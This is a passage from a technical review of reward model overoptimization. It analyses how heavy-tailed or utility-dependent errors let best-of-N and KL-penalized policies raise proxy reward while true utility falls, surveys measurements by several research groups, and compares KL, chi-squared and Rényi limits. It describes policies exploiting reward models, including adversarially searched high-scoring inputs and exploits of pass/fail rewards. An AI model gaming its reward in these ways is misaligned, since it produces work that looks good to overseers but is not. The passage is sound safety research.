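Gui and colleagues checked these predictions with simulated scores, using N up to 512 and 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. In their main tests, utility was uniform with mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with the score ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. They counted a decline only when its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, after allowing for having picked the peak from the same data.

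With normal errors, average utility did not decline at any of the six correlations. With Laplace errors, the results were consistent with a plateau and showed no confirmed decline. With t-distributed errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, utility declined at all six correlations. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and made it start at a larger N. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the subsequent drop from 0.50 to 0.30.

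When utility was normally distributed, and so unbounded, it declined less often within the tested range. Theorem 5 still implies that the t-distributed errors eventually bring utility back to its mean as N grows, but high utility continues to affect which sample is picked until N is larger.

### A decline beyond the largest N tested

With ν = 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at N = 512, even though the t-distribution is heavy-tailed and theory predicts an eventual return to the mean. The advantage over a random response shrinks roughly like N^(−1/ν), which at N = 512 is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Reaching 0.08 with ν = 30 would take an N of about 3 × 10^32.

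No test at a limited N can rule out a later decline. Gui and colleagues show that if two reward models differ only in how they rank the top fraction δ of responses, their average utilities under best-of-N differ by at most Nδ times the range of utility. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 and errors are normal, except that one response in a million gets a heavy-tailed error. At N = 1,000, these rare errors change average utility by at most 0.001. But as N grows, they increasingly dominate the highest scores, and average utility returns to its value at N = 1 instead of approaching its maximum. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest N tested.

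A decline that starts at a billion responses is harmless to someone who will never draw more than 1,000. But reinforcement learning can make a response far more than 1,000 times as likely, so good results from best-of-1,000 are weak evidence that training a policy on the same reward model would be safe.

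## Is true utility safe when the errors are light-tailed?

Light-tailed errors protect true utility only under further conditions, most importantly that error is independent of utility. If the two are independent and very large errors are rare enough, stronger optimization eventually raises average utility as far as it can go. If poor responses tend to have larger errors, utility can fall even when the errors are normally distributed or the proxy reward has an upper limit. Experiments since 2022 have measured such falls in both training and response selection.

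### Independent errors

Kwa and colleagues prove two results for light-tailed errors. Theorem 4 covers the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. If utility V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

The factorization of the tilted policy gives a short proof. With independence, training multiplies the probability of each utility level v by exp(v/β), up to a constant, whatever the errors are. For any level c, the probability of responses with utility above c + 1 therefore grows by a factor of at least exp(1/β) relative to those with utility below c. This factor grows without limit as β falls, so nearly all the probability ends up on utilities of at least c, however high c is. If V has a maximum, average utility approaches it. The printed proof is different, and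 its last step treats a term as infinite when that term is half of the limit in question.

Theorem 6 reaches the same conclusion for the method of Theorem 5, which picks a random response with a proxy reward above a threshold t. Utility may have any distribution with a finite mean and no upper limit, but the error must be independent of it, and the ratio

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t)

must go to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. Responses with higher utility, which need smaller errors to pass the threshold, then crowd out the rest.

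Suppose utility and error are both normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, as in the simulation by Kwa and colleagues. Tilting raises the average of a normal quantity by its variance divided by β, so utility rises by 4/β and the error by 1/β. Utility therefore makes up 80% of every gain in proxy reward. At β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 10 and utility by 8, at a KL of 10 nats. Without any error, the same 10 nats would have raised utility by 8.9. Utility's share is also 80% under best-of-N, where the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average proxy reward of 7.2 and an average utility of 5.8.

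Utility's share of the gain is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is utility and X is the error. Gao and colleagues derive this rule for normally distributed utility and independent errors. It is exact when the errors are also normal and approximate when they are confined to a narrow range. They call the shortfall in utility regressional Goodhart. If the error's standard deviation were three times that of utility, only 10% of the gain would be utility, but more proxy reward would still always mean more utility.

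### Exponential tails and rare errors

Theorem 4 fails for exponential tails, even though they count as light. The theorem requires an optimal policy at every β, which exists only if the upper tail of U shrinks faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does.

If the error is independent and exponential with mean 1, no optimal policy exists at β = 1 or below. As β falls toward 1, the average error grows without limit, while a standard normal utility rises by only 1/β, which stays below 1 however loose the KL cap is. A cap of 10 nats gives β = 1.08, so utility rises by 0.92 and the error by 12.2. Without the error, utility could have risen by 4.5 under the same cap. Gui and colleagues found a similar plateau for best-of-N when errors have a Laplace distribution. Theorem 6 explicitly excludes exponential errors because for them the ratio above is 1/e at every t. If utility has the exponential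 tail and the error is normal, the lack of an optimal policy at low β is harmless, because average utility already grows without limit as β falls toward a positive value.

Both theorems describe the limit of very strong optimization, and utility can fall before reaching that limit. Suppose 99% of errors are 0 and 1% are 10, independently of a standard normal utility. Responses that score at least 1 have an average utility of 1.43. For those that score at least 3, the average is 0.39, because most of them have an error of 10. To score above 10, even a response with that error needs positive utility, so average utility rises again as the threshold increases further.

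Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N never loses utility as N grows if the error is independent of utility and has a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upward. This holds for any distribution of utility. Normal, exponential and Laplace densities are all log-concave. If the error's density is not log-concave, a higher score is in some cases evidence of lower utility. KL-penalized policies don't have this problem when error and utility are independent, because lowering β makes the factor exp(v/β) favor high utility more strongly.

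### When the size of the error depends on utility

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that true utility is safe, even when they average zero at every level of utility, so that the reward model is never systematically wrong. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise.

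Only about 1 response in 3.5 million has a utility above 5. But about 1 in 190 has a mediocre utility and an error large enough to bring its score above 5, so nearly all responses that score above 5 are mediocre. The table compares their average utility with that in two other cases.

| Threshold t | No error | Error only when utility is between −1 and 1 | Independent error of 10 in 1% of responses |
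| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 5.19 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 10.10 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 15.07 | 0.70 | 5.19 |

Kwa and colleagues state that average utility in their example goes to 0 as the threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1. Among the mediocre responses, the error is independent of utility, so by the reasoning behind Theorem 6, a rising threshold increasingly selects the best of them, whose utility is close to 1. Their conclusion still holds, because average utility stays below 1, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of utility for all responses. The limit also depends on which responses have the noisy scores. If the error occurred only for utilities between −1 and 0, the limit would be 0. If it occurred only between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

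Training with a KL penalty has the same weakness. If the error at utility v is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²(v), tilting multiplies the probability of v by

exp(v/β + σ²(v)/(2β²)),

up to a constant. As β falls, the second term grows faster than the first, so a difference in variance eventually outweighs a difference in utility. In the counterexample, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has an average utility of 0.89, compared with 10 if there were no error.

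Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for best-of-N. If utility is bounded, errors are normal and one utility level has the largest error variance, the average utility of the selected response approaches that level as N grows. They tested this with utility spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and errors whose standard deviation was 7.4 times as large at the lowest utility as at the highest. With standard deviations of 2.7 and 0.37, for instance, a response with the lowest utility has about a 1 in 450 chance of scoring above 6, compared with less than 1 in 10^30 for a response with the highest utility.

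They reused the six correlations and the values of N from their main tests. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, average utility peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 respectively, then declined. At 0.5, it fell by 1.94 from its peak. Since the peak was at most 1.73, the selected responses ended up worse than randomly chosen ones, whose average utility is 0. At 0.8, it fell by 0.60, even though the score still had a ranking accuracy of 83%. Average utility did not decline by N = 512 at correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, or at any correlation when the best responses had the largest errors.

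### The measurements by Gao and colleagues

The best-known measurement of overoptimization in language models comes from Gao and colleagues. They started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on example answers and trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on choices made by the larger gold model. The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so the labels contained no random noise. The researchers then optimized each proxy with PPO or best-of-N and tracked the gold score.

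Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- Best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the formulas, best-of-N loses its whole gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000, where the KL is about 10 nats.

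Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell over a much larger range of KL than with best-of-N, so the same KL cap can allow very different amounts of overoptimization depending on the method. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy reward instead, the results were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

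Independent normal errors would make the gold score proportional to d, with b equal to zero, and Gao and colleagues interpret a on that basis. The proxy score also rose roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which its slope exceeds a can be read as the regressional loss. That loss alone cannot make the gold score fall, so they conclude that either the noise violates the assumptions of their rule or something other than regressional Goodhart is involved.

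Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL, but helped the gold score no more than early stopping did. Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold, they left it out of their other experiments. PPO also implicitly penalizes movement away from a recent version of the policy. This implicit penalty appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on distance from the initial policy, though they did not know why.

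### Later measurements

The formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train a policy directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with a win rate, which measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. Correcting for answer length changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

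In 2026, Aouad and colleagues revisited the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected up to 300,000 comparisons, covering 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and asked how the amount of data and the KL together limit the gain. For normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

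where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum is the familiar light-tailed limit. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

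If each prompt had 300 relevant comparisons, the gain could not exceed 3.6σ, and KL beyond 6.4 nats would not raise this limit. Ten times as much data would raise it only to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues report that a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their measurements, for both best-of-N and tilted policies. Their result also suggests a practical limit on Theorem 4. The theorem assumes a proxy that keeps reflecting differences in utility however high the utility is, and a finite set of comparisons cannot provide such a proxy.

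### What could explain a decline

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, so their errors are probably light-tailed too. Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility should not cause overoptimization in the limit, so Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and utility explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. A policy trained toward high error may produce features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that responses with high errors would be no worse than others.

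They allow two other explanations. Better search methods might reveal heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not. They do not mention a further possibility for best-of-N, which is that rare errors of a moderate, fixed size can lower utility over a wide range of N even if the errors are bounded and independent of utility, as in the last column of the table.

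If optimization makes responses worse on average than the reference policy's, error and utility must be dependent. A fall from a peak is less conclusive evidence of dependence. When error and utility are independent, a response with higher utility needs a smaller error to reach any given score, so selecting for high scores cannot favor lower utility overall. This is true for both light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, and for best-of-N, thresholds and tilting.

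Gui and colleagues observed such cases when they tested 13 reward models on five kinds of tasks, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. On that set, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the rate of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

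The incorrect programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, more often free of syntax errors and more likely to include a description of the function. Gui and colleagues present these as correlations and do not claim that these features caused the high scores. The six reward models also had ranking accuracies of only 39% to 54% on these problems, where guessing would give 50%, so their errors were not confined to the highest scores.

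The dependence can vary with the model that writes the responses. When Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, the ones that Eurus-RM-7B, one of the six reward models, scored highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the highest-scored programs were correct 13 points less often than average. Results for one policy may therefore not hold for another, or for the same policy after training changes it.

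### Competition for limited resources

Error and utility can also be dependent because the proxy leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources in which a person values several attributes but the reward covers only some of them. Improving the rewarded attributes takes resources away from the others. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete reward indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low.

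A small example of the same kind shows that this has little to do with heavy tails. Suppose a response of fixed length uses a share s of its words to answer the question and the rest to warn about risks. Its utility is ln(s) + ln(1 − s), which is highest at an even split, but the proxy reward is only ln(s), which never exceeds 0. The error, −ln(1 − s), grows as the warnings shrink. If all shares are equally likely under the reference policy, the error has an exponential distribution with mean 1.

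| β | Average proxy reward | Average utility | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −1.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −3.11 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −5.21 | 3.63 |

As β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the proxy reward rises by 0.08 and utility drops by 2.1. Utility keeps falling without limit as β approaches zero. Best-of-N has the same effect here, and with N = 101 it produces exactly the policy in the last row. The optimal policy lowers utility by neglecting what the reward omits. It has no extreme scores to exploit, since the best possible score is only 1 above the reference average.

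Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the reward depend on every attribute, or letting the person revise the reward over time, can lead to higher utility in their model. In the example, a developer who noticed the missing warnings could add a term for them, and the optimum would move back toward an even split.

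## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

The few open reward models that researchers have tested mostly give light-tailed scores, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. But the tests measured the proxy reward, not the error, and the samples were too small to include very rare responses. Light-tailed scores also don't guarantee that the highest-scoring responses are good. On programming problems, one of the tested models gave its highest scores mostly to wrong answers.

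### Recognizing a heavy tail in a sample

A histogram shows little of the tail, so statisticians also use quantile plots and the Hill estimator. A quantile plot compares the sorted values of a sample with those expected from a reference distribution at the same ranks. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. The exponential distribution is a useful reference because it lies on the border between light and heavy tails. With the sample on the vertical axis, the upper end of the plot flattens for a normal tail and keeps getting steeper for a heavy one.

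The Hill estimator uses only the k largest values. Sort the sample from the largest value, x_1, downward. The estimate is

H = (1/k) · [ln(x_1/x_(k+1)) + … + ln(x_k/x_(k+1))].

For a power law P(X > x) = 1/x^a, H estimates 1/a at any cutoff, so researchers calculate it for many values of k and look for a range over which it stays level. The table gives the values to expect in very large samples.

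| Tail | Cutoff for top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in a million | Hill estimate at each cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (variance 1) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 0.13, 0.06, 0.04 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.18, 0.10, 0.07 |
| P(X > x) = exp(−√x) | 21 | 85 | 191 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.14 |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 4.6 | 22 | 100 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The tail exp(−√x) is heavy, but its Hill estimate keeps falling, as it does for the light tails. An estimate that never levels off is therefore evidence against a power law but not against every heavy tail. An exponential quantile plot would show that this tail is heavy, because its quantiles grow much faster than those of the exponential distribution.

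The Hill estimate also depends on where zero is on the scale. Adding 10 to every value lowers the power law's estimate at the top 1% from 0.33 to 0.13, the same as for the normal distribution. This is a problem for reward models because human comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward.

### Why the error is hard to measure

Researchers can observe the proxy reward but not the error, so Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed proxy reward as strong evidence of light-tailed error. The exception is when utility offsets a heavy-tailed error, which seems plausible in one form. If a reward model gives an ordinary score of 0 to a response with a utility of −1,000, the error is 1,000, but the score doesn't reveal it. Training on that score would not particularly favor the response, but would not discourage it either.

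Whether a policy can reach a very high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence depends only on the tail of the proxy reward. If that tail is light, no policy can do this, however the error is distributed.

Tasks with checkable answers let researchers observe error directly. If every incorrect answer has the same utility, differences between the scores of incorrect answers to a problem are entirely error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above each level. The curve flattens out if the tail is heavy, is straight if it is exponential, and keeps getting steeper if it is normal. They did not try this on their public data, which had only 32 responses per prompt.

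Another difficulty is the limited size of any sample. The scores of a finite set of responses are never heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can behave as if they were over the range that optimization can reach. That range can extend far beyond any sample. A sample of 30,000 responses has only a 3% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. Even if the sample contains no exploits, their total probability could be as high as 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

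Samples of this size can still rule out a tail that is heavy throughout. When the tail is exp(−√x), about 1 draw in 30,000 exceeds 106, compared with 4.0 for a standard normal distribution. But samples of this size can't rule out a distribution that looks normal except for a few rare exploits with enormous scores.

The theory also concerns the responses to a single prompt, and the shape of the tail can differ between prompts. Hsu and colleagues calculated Hill estimates for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that the estimates varied widely. They scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and measured how far each response fell short of the maximum. They call a tail "heavy" when many responses are close to the top score, so their estimates are not evidence of heavy tails in the sense used here. But the variation suggests that combining responses from many prompts could hide a few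 prompts with unusual tails. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the Hill estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that a distribution with several peaks can mislead it.

### The measurements by Kwa and colleagues

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Berkeley's Starling 7B-alpha, which had both done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat, each of which had at most 133 tokens and began with five random ones.

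| Reward model | Inputs | Distribution of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | ambiguous |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 Llama texts | approximately normal, with a longer lower tail |

(One sentence in their paper names Llama as the second model that scored the random sequences, but the figure caption and the results name Starling.)

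In the ambiguous case, Starling's scores had a slightly longer upper tail than lower tail and were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution. The exponential quantile plot included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of the range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail. If 0.20 were the true long-run value, the scores would follow a power law of 1/x⁵. But an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, also gives an estimate of about 0.2 near the top 1%, so the estimate can't be used to determine whether the tail is heavy or light.

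The results for the Llama texts were clearer. The Hill estimate did not level off, which is evidence against a power law, and the exponential plot bent downward, which is evidence against heavy tails in general. Kwa and colleagues give this test more weight because a language model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

Even so, texts that begin with five random tokens are not typical answers to users' questions, and most responses in actual use are longer than 133 tokens. The sample also provides little evidence about exploits with a total probability below about 1 in 5,300.

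### Searching for extreme scores

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), which repeatedly replaces tokens in a sequence to raise its score. ACG is a faster version of a method for finding text that gets around a model's safety training. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens and took about eight hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

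The best input had a reward of 2.2377, and the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1,339.70. That is a probability of about 1 in 10^582. Suppose a policy produces this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is approximately

0.01 · [ln(0.01) + 1,339.70] = 13.35 nats.

Kwa and colleagues say that this policy would raise the average reward by only 0.02571. They print the calculation as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), which equals 0.0190. Their result is correct if Llama's average reward is −0.3329, because the gain is then

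0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257.

So the printed formula appears to be missing a minus sign. With either figure, the gain is tiny for such a large KL. For comparison, choosing at random from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses also has a KL of 13.35 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed, this would raise the average reward by about 4.8 standard deviations. The input would need to score 480 standard deviations above the average to achieve the same gain by appearing in 1% of responses.

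This conclusion would hardly change even if an exploit had many equivalent forms. If 10^100 other sequences had the same score and probability, the KL would fall only from 13.35 to 11.05 nats.

The test is weakened by its search method, which looked for high rewards without considering how likely the text was. On average, each token in the best input had a probability of about 1 in 24,000, similar to a random draw from a large vocabulary. A search that balanced reward against probability might find lower-scoring exploits that require far less KL. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only a small part of a space of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

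The example is also more informative about a KL cap than about a weak penalty. A policy that always produced the input would have a KL of about 1,340 nats. At β = 0.001, the default in *SimHack*, the penalty would be 1.34, less than the input's lead of 2.57 over Llama's average. The penalty alone would therefore not make the input worse than an average response. However, training would be very unlikely to find the input, and more probable responses with similar scores would outweigh it.

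### What researchers have measured since

Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results may not apply to the reward models that large developers now use. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that common open reward models "often appear approximately light-tailed" on prompts like those in their training data. They also plotted the scores of their own reward model and found them close to light-tailed, so they had to make the rewards artificially heavy-tailed for their training experiments.

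Their introduction cites Kwa and colleagues for the claim that heavy tails occur in reward model scores. The citation is misleading because Kwa and colleagues proved what would happen if the tails were heavy, but the tails they measured were mostly light.

Zhang and colleagues report that TOMPA, a 2026 work by a different Zhang and colleagues, also used search to find nonsensical outputs that receive abnormally high scores. Such outputs show that a reward model can make large errors outside its usual inputs. As with the input found by ACG, whether these outputs matter under a KL limit depends on how likely they are under the reference policy.

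### Are the highest-scoring answers correct?

One can also check whether the highest-scoring responses are good, without estimating the tail of the error. Gui and colleagues did this in October 2026 for their 65 combinations of reward model and task. The data came from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt. The responses were generated by Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The tasks covered mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with about 510 prompts each.

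In the six combinations that failed, all on the MBPP+ programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average. One of the six reward models was Starling 7B-alpha, which failed here even though its scores for Llama's texts had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues.

Only one of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise and fall. Its rate of correct answers peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.0). For four of the others, including Starling, choosing between even two responses was worse than taking one at random, so their failures did not depend on extreme scores that only a large N would reach.

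As a check, Gui and colleagues included a simple rule that scores responses by length. Its highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average on all five tasks, so the method can detect a bad scoring rule outside programming. The six failures also remained when they broke ties between scores in 200 different random orders. The number of failures depended slightly on how they defined the top group. When they used the top two responses instead of the top four, a seventh combination failed, on graduate-level science, and when they used the top eight, Eurus narrowly passed.

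They then asked which measurements could predict where a lower N would help. They split the prompts for each combination in half, chose the best limit on N using one half, and tested it on the other. The limit clearly improved the results in nine of the 130 tests, eight on programming and one on graduate-level science. For each measurement, they calculated how often it ranked one of these nine as riskier than one of the other 121.

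| Measurement | Correct ranking | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness of the top-scoring eighth | 98% | 95–100% |
| Overall ranking accuracy | 97% | 93–100% |
| Spread of the highest scores | 36% | 13–59% |

Guessing would give 50%. The spread of the highest scores, the only one of these measurements that can be computed without knowing the correct answers, was of no use. This makes sense, because the spread doesn't show whether the highest scores belong to correct or incorrect responses. But with only nine positive cases, the comparison is fairly uncertain.

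### A failure on mathematics problems

In a separate experiment with more responses per prompt, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. When the reward models were given the question, best-of-N showed no statistically clear decline on either set of problems.

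The exception was the Tulu-3 8B reward model on MATH-500 when it received only the answers. The rate of correct answers peaked at N = 4, compared with N = 64 when the model also received the question. Without the question, the rate had dropped by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256 (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average without the question, compared with 5.4 points more often with it.

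The failure does not seem to have happened because the reward model couldn't see the question. When Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a placeholder but kept the normal chat format, the failure disappeared. The peak was at N = 96, and the drop of 0.8 points after it could easily have been chance. When they gave the model a question from a different problem, the peak moved to N = 16, but again there was no clear decline afterward.

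The version that failed presented the answer as the user's message, and this unusual format may have caused the problem. A preference for long answers did not cause it, since the highest-scoring answers in that version were shorter than the others and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

The peak at N = 64 is uncertain, because the 0.5-point decline after it was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for an exact 16-fold drop in the best N than for the claim that a change in input format can make the top of a ranking unreliable. It also shows that developers should test a reward model on the same input format it will receive in use.

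None of these experiments estimates how fast the error's tail shrinks, and they cover only what best-of-32 or best-of-256 can reach.

### Will future rewards have heavier tails?

Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors may become more common as developers train on new kinds of rewards. Their main example is an agent that trades stocks and receives its profit as the reward. Financial returns are heavy-tailed. Other outcomes, such as a company's revenue or the size of an audience, also have no natural maximum.

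A reward can be heavy-tailed without its error being heavy-tailed. If profit is exactly what the designers want, a policy that makes rare, enormous profits more common serves them well. The danger is large errors in measuring profit. Suppose a market simulator has a bug that records a profit a million times that of a normal day, and the reference policy triggers it once in a billion days. A policy that triggers it once in 10,000 days would raise the average reward by about 100 normal days' profit, at a KL of about 0.001 nats from the reference policy.

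Clipping the reward at a maximum would prevent this, but it could also hide real differences. Suppose a trading strategy earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest, for an average loss of 9.01 a day. If training limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the strategy appears to earn 0.98 a day, so it looks better than a safe one that always earns 0.5. Kwa and colleagues note more generally that an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. They add that clipping does less harm when the reward was only a rough guide to begin with, as with scores in Atari games, where researchers often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

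But many developers now train on pass/fail rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. These rewards can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no error can be larger than 1. *Countdown-Code* showed that models can still exploit them, even when an exploit earns no more than a correct solution.

For a reward between 0 and 1, a policy can raise its average by at most √(KL/2). At 0.001 nats, that is a gain of only about 0.02, so nothing like the profit from the simulator bug is possible. At 2 nats, the limit reaches 1, the whole range of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, and a policy needs only 6.9 nats to use an exploit in every response if the reference policy uses it in 1 of every 1,000. A bounded reward therefore prevents very large gains at a tiny KL, but it doesn't stop a policy from fully exploiting the reward at the KL values developers have allowed.

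## Do other limits work better than KL?

In theory, several other limits handle heavy-tailed errors better than a KL limit. Under KL, an exploit that becomes a million times more common adds a penalty of only ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, each time the policy uses it. Chi-squared and Rényi limits depend on the density ratio itself, or on a power of it, so they penalize sharp increases in rare responses far more. Evidence from training is more limited, and these limits suppress rare good responses as readily as exploits.

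### Charging for the density ratio

Write w(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ π_ref(y) · (w(y) − 1)² = E_π[w] − 1.

KL is the average of ln w over the trained policy's responses, and χ² is the average of w minus 1. (Some authors halve χ².) If training raises an exploit from 1% to 10% of responses, the KL is 0.144 nats and χ² is 0.82.

A short argument shows how far a policy can raise the proxy reward at a given χ². Let μ and σ be the reward's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The gain in average reward is

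E_π[U] − μ = Σ π_ref(y) · (w(y) − 1) · (U(y) − μ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that such a sum is at most the square root of Σ π_ref · (w − 1)² times the square root of Σ π_ref · (U − μ)². The first factor is √χ² and the second is σ, so

E_π[U] − μ ≤ σ · √χ².

The reward needs only a finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. The 1/x³ power law has a standard deviation of 0.87, so any policy that raises the average reward by 15 must have a χ² of at least 300. The policies that achieved this gain at almost no KL have a much higher χ², which grows as their KL shrinks.

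| Threshold t | Rise in average error | KL (nats) | χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.151 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.0 | 0.00029 | 100,000,000 |

A χ² cap also helps true utility. In the earlier example, utility was standard normal, and exploits had an error of 10,000 and a total probability of one in a billion. A KL cap of 0.1 nats let the proxy reward rise by 68 while utility rose by less than 0.002. Under a χ² cap of 0.1, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward raises it by 0.33 and raises utility by 0.30. Without exploits, utility would rise by 0.32.

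This protection depends on the variance. If the same exploits had an error of 1,000,000, they would raise σ from about 1 to 32. With χ² still capped at 0.1, the proxy reward would rise by 10 and utility by only 0.01. If the variance is infinite, a χ² limit can fail as completely as a KL limit. Under the power law P(X > x) = 1/x^1.5, a policy with a χ² of 0.01 can increase the average error by 30 by raising the chance of an error above 100 million from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 10 million.

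Rényi divergences of higher order can handle such tails. For an order α above 1,

D_α = ln(E_π[w^(α−1)]) / (α − 1).

D_α approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. It never decreases as α increases. The policy just described has a D_4 of 6.1, and raising its threshold would increase this. A cap on D_α bounds the gain if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). For a 1/x^1.5 tail, this condition holds for any α above 3.

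### Linear instead of exponential reweighting

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest average reward under a cap on D_α. Each response's density ratio is proportional to

(U(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) if U(y) is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise.

The threshold t depends on the cap. At α = 2 (χ²), the ratio rises linearly with the reward. If the cap is loose enough, the policy produces only the highest-scoring responses.

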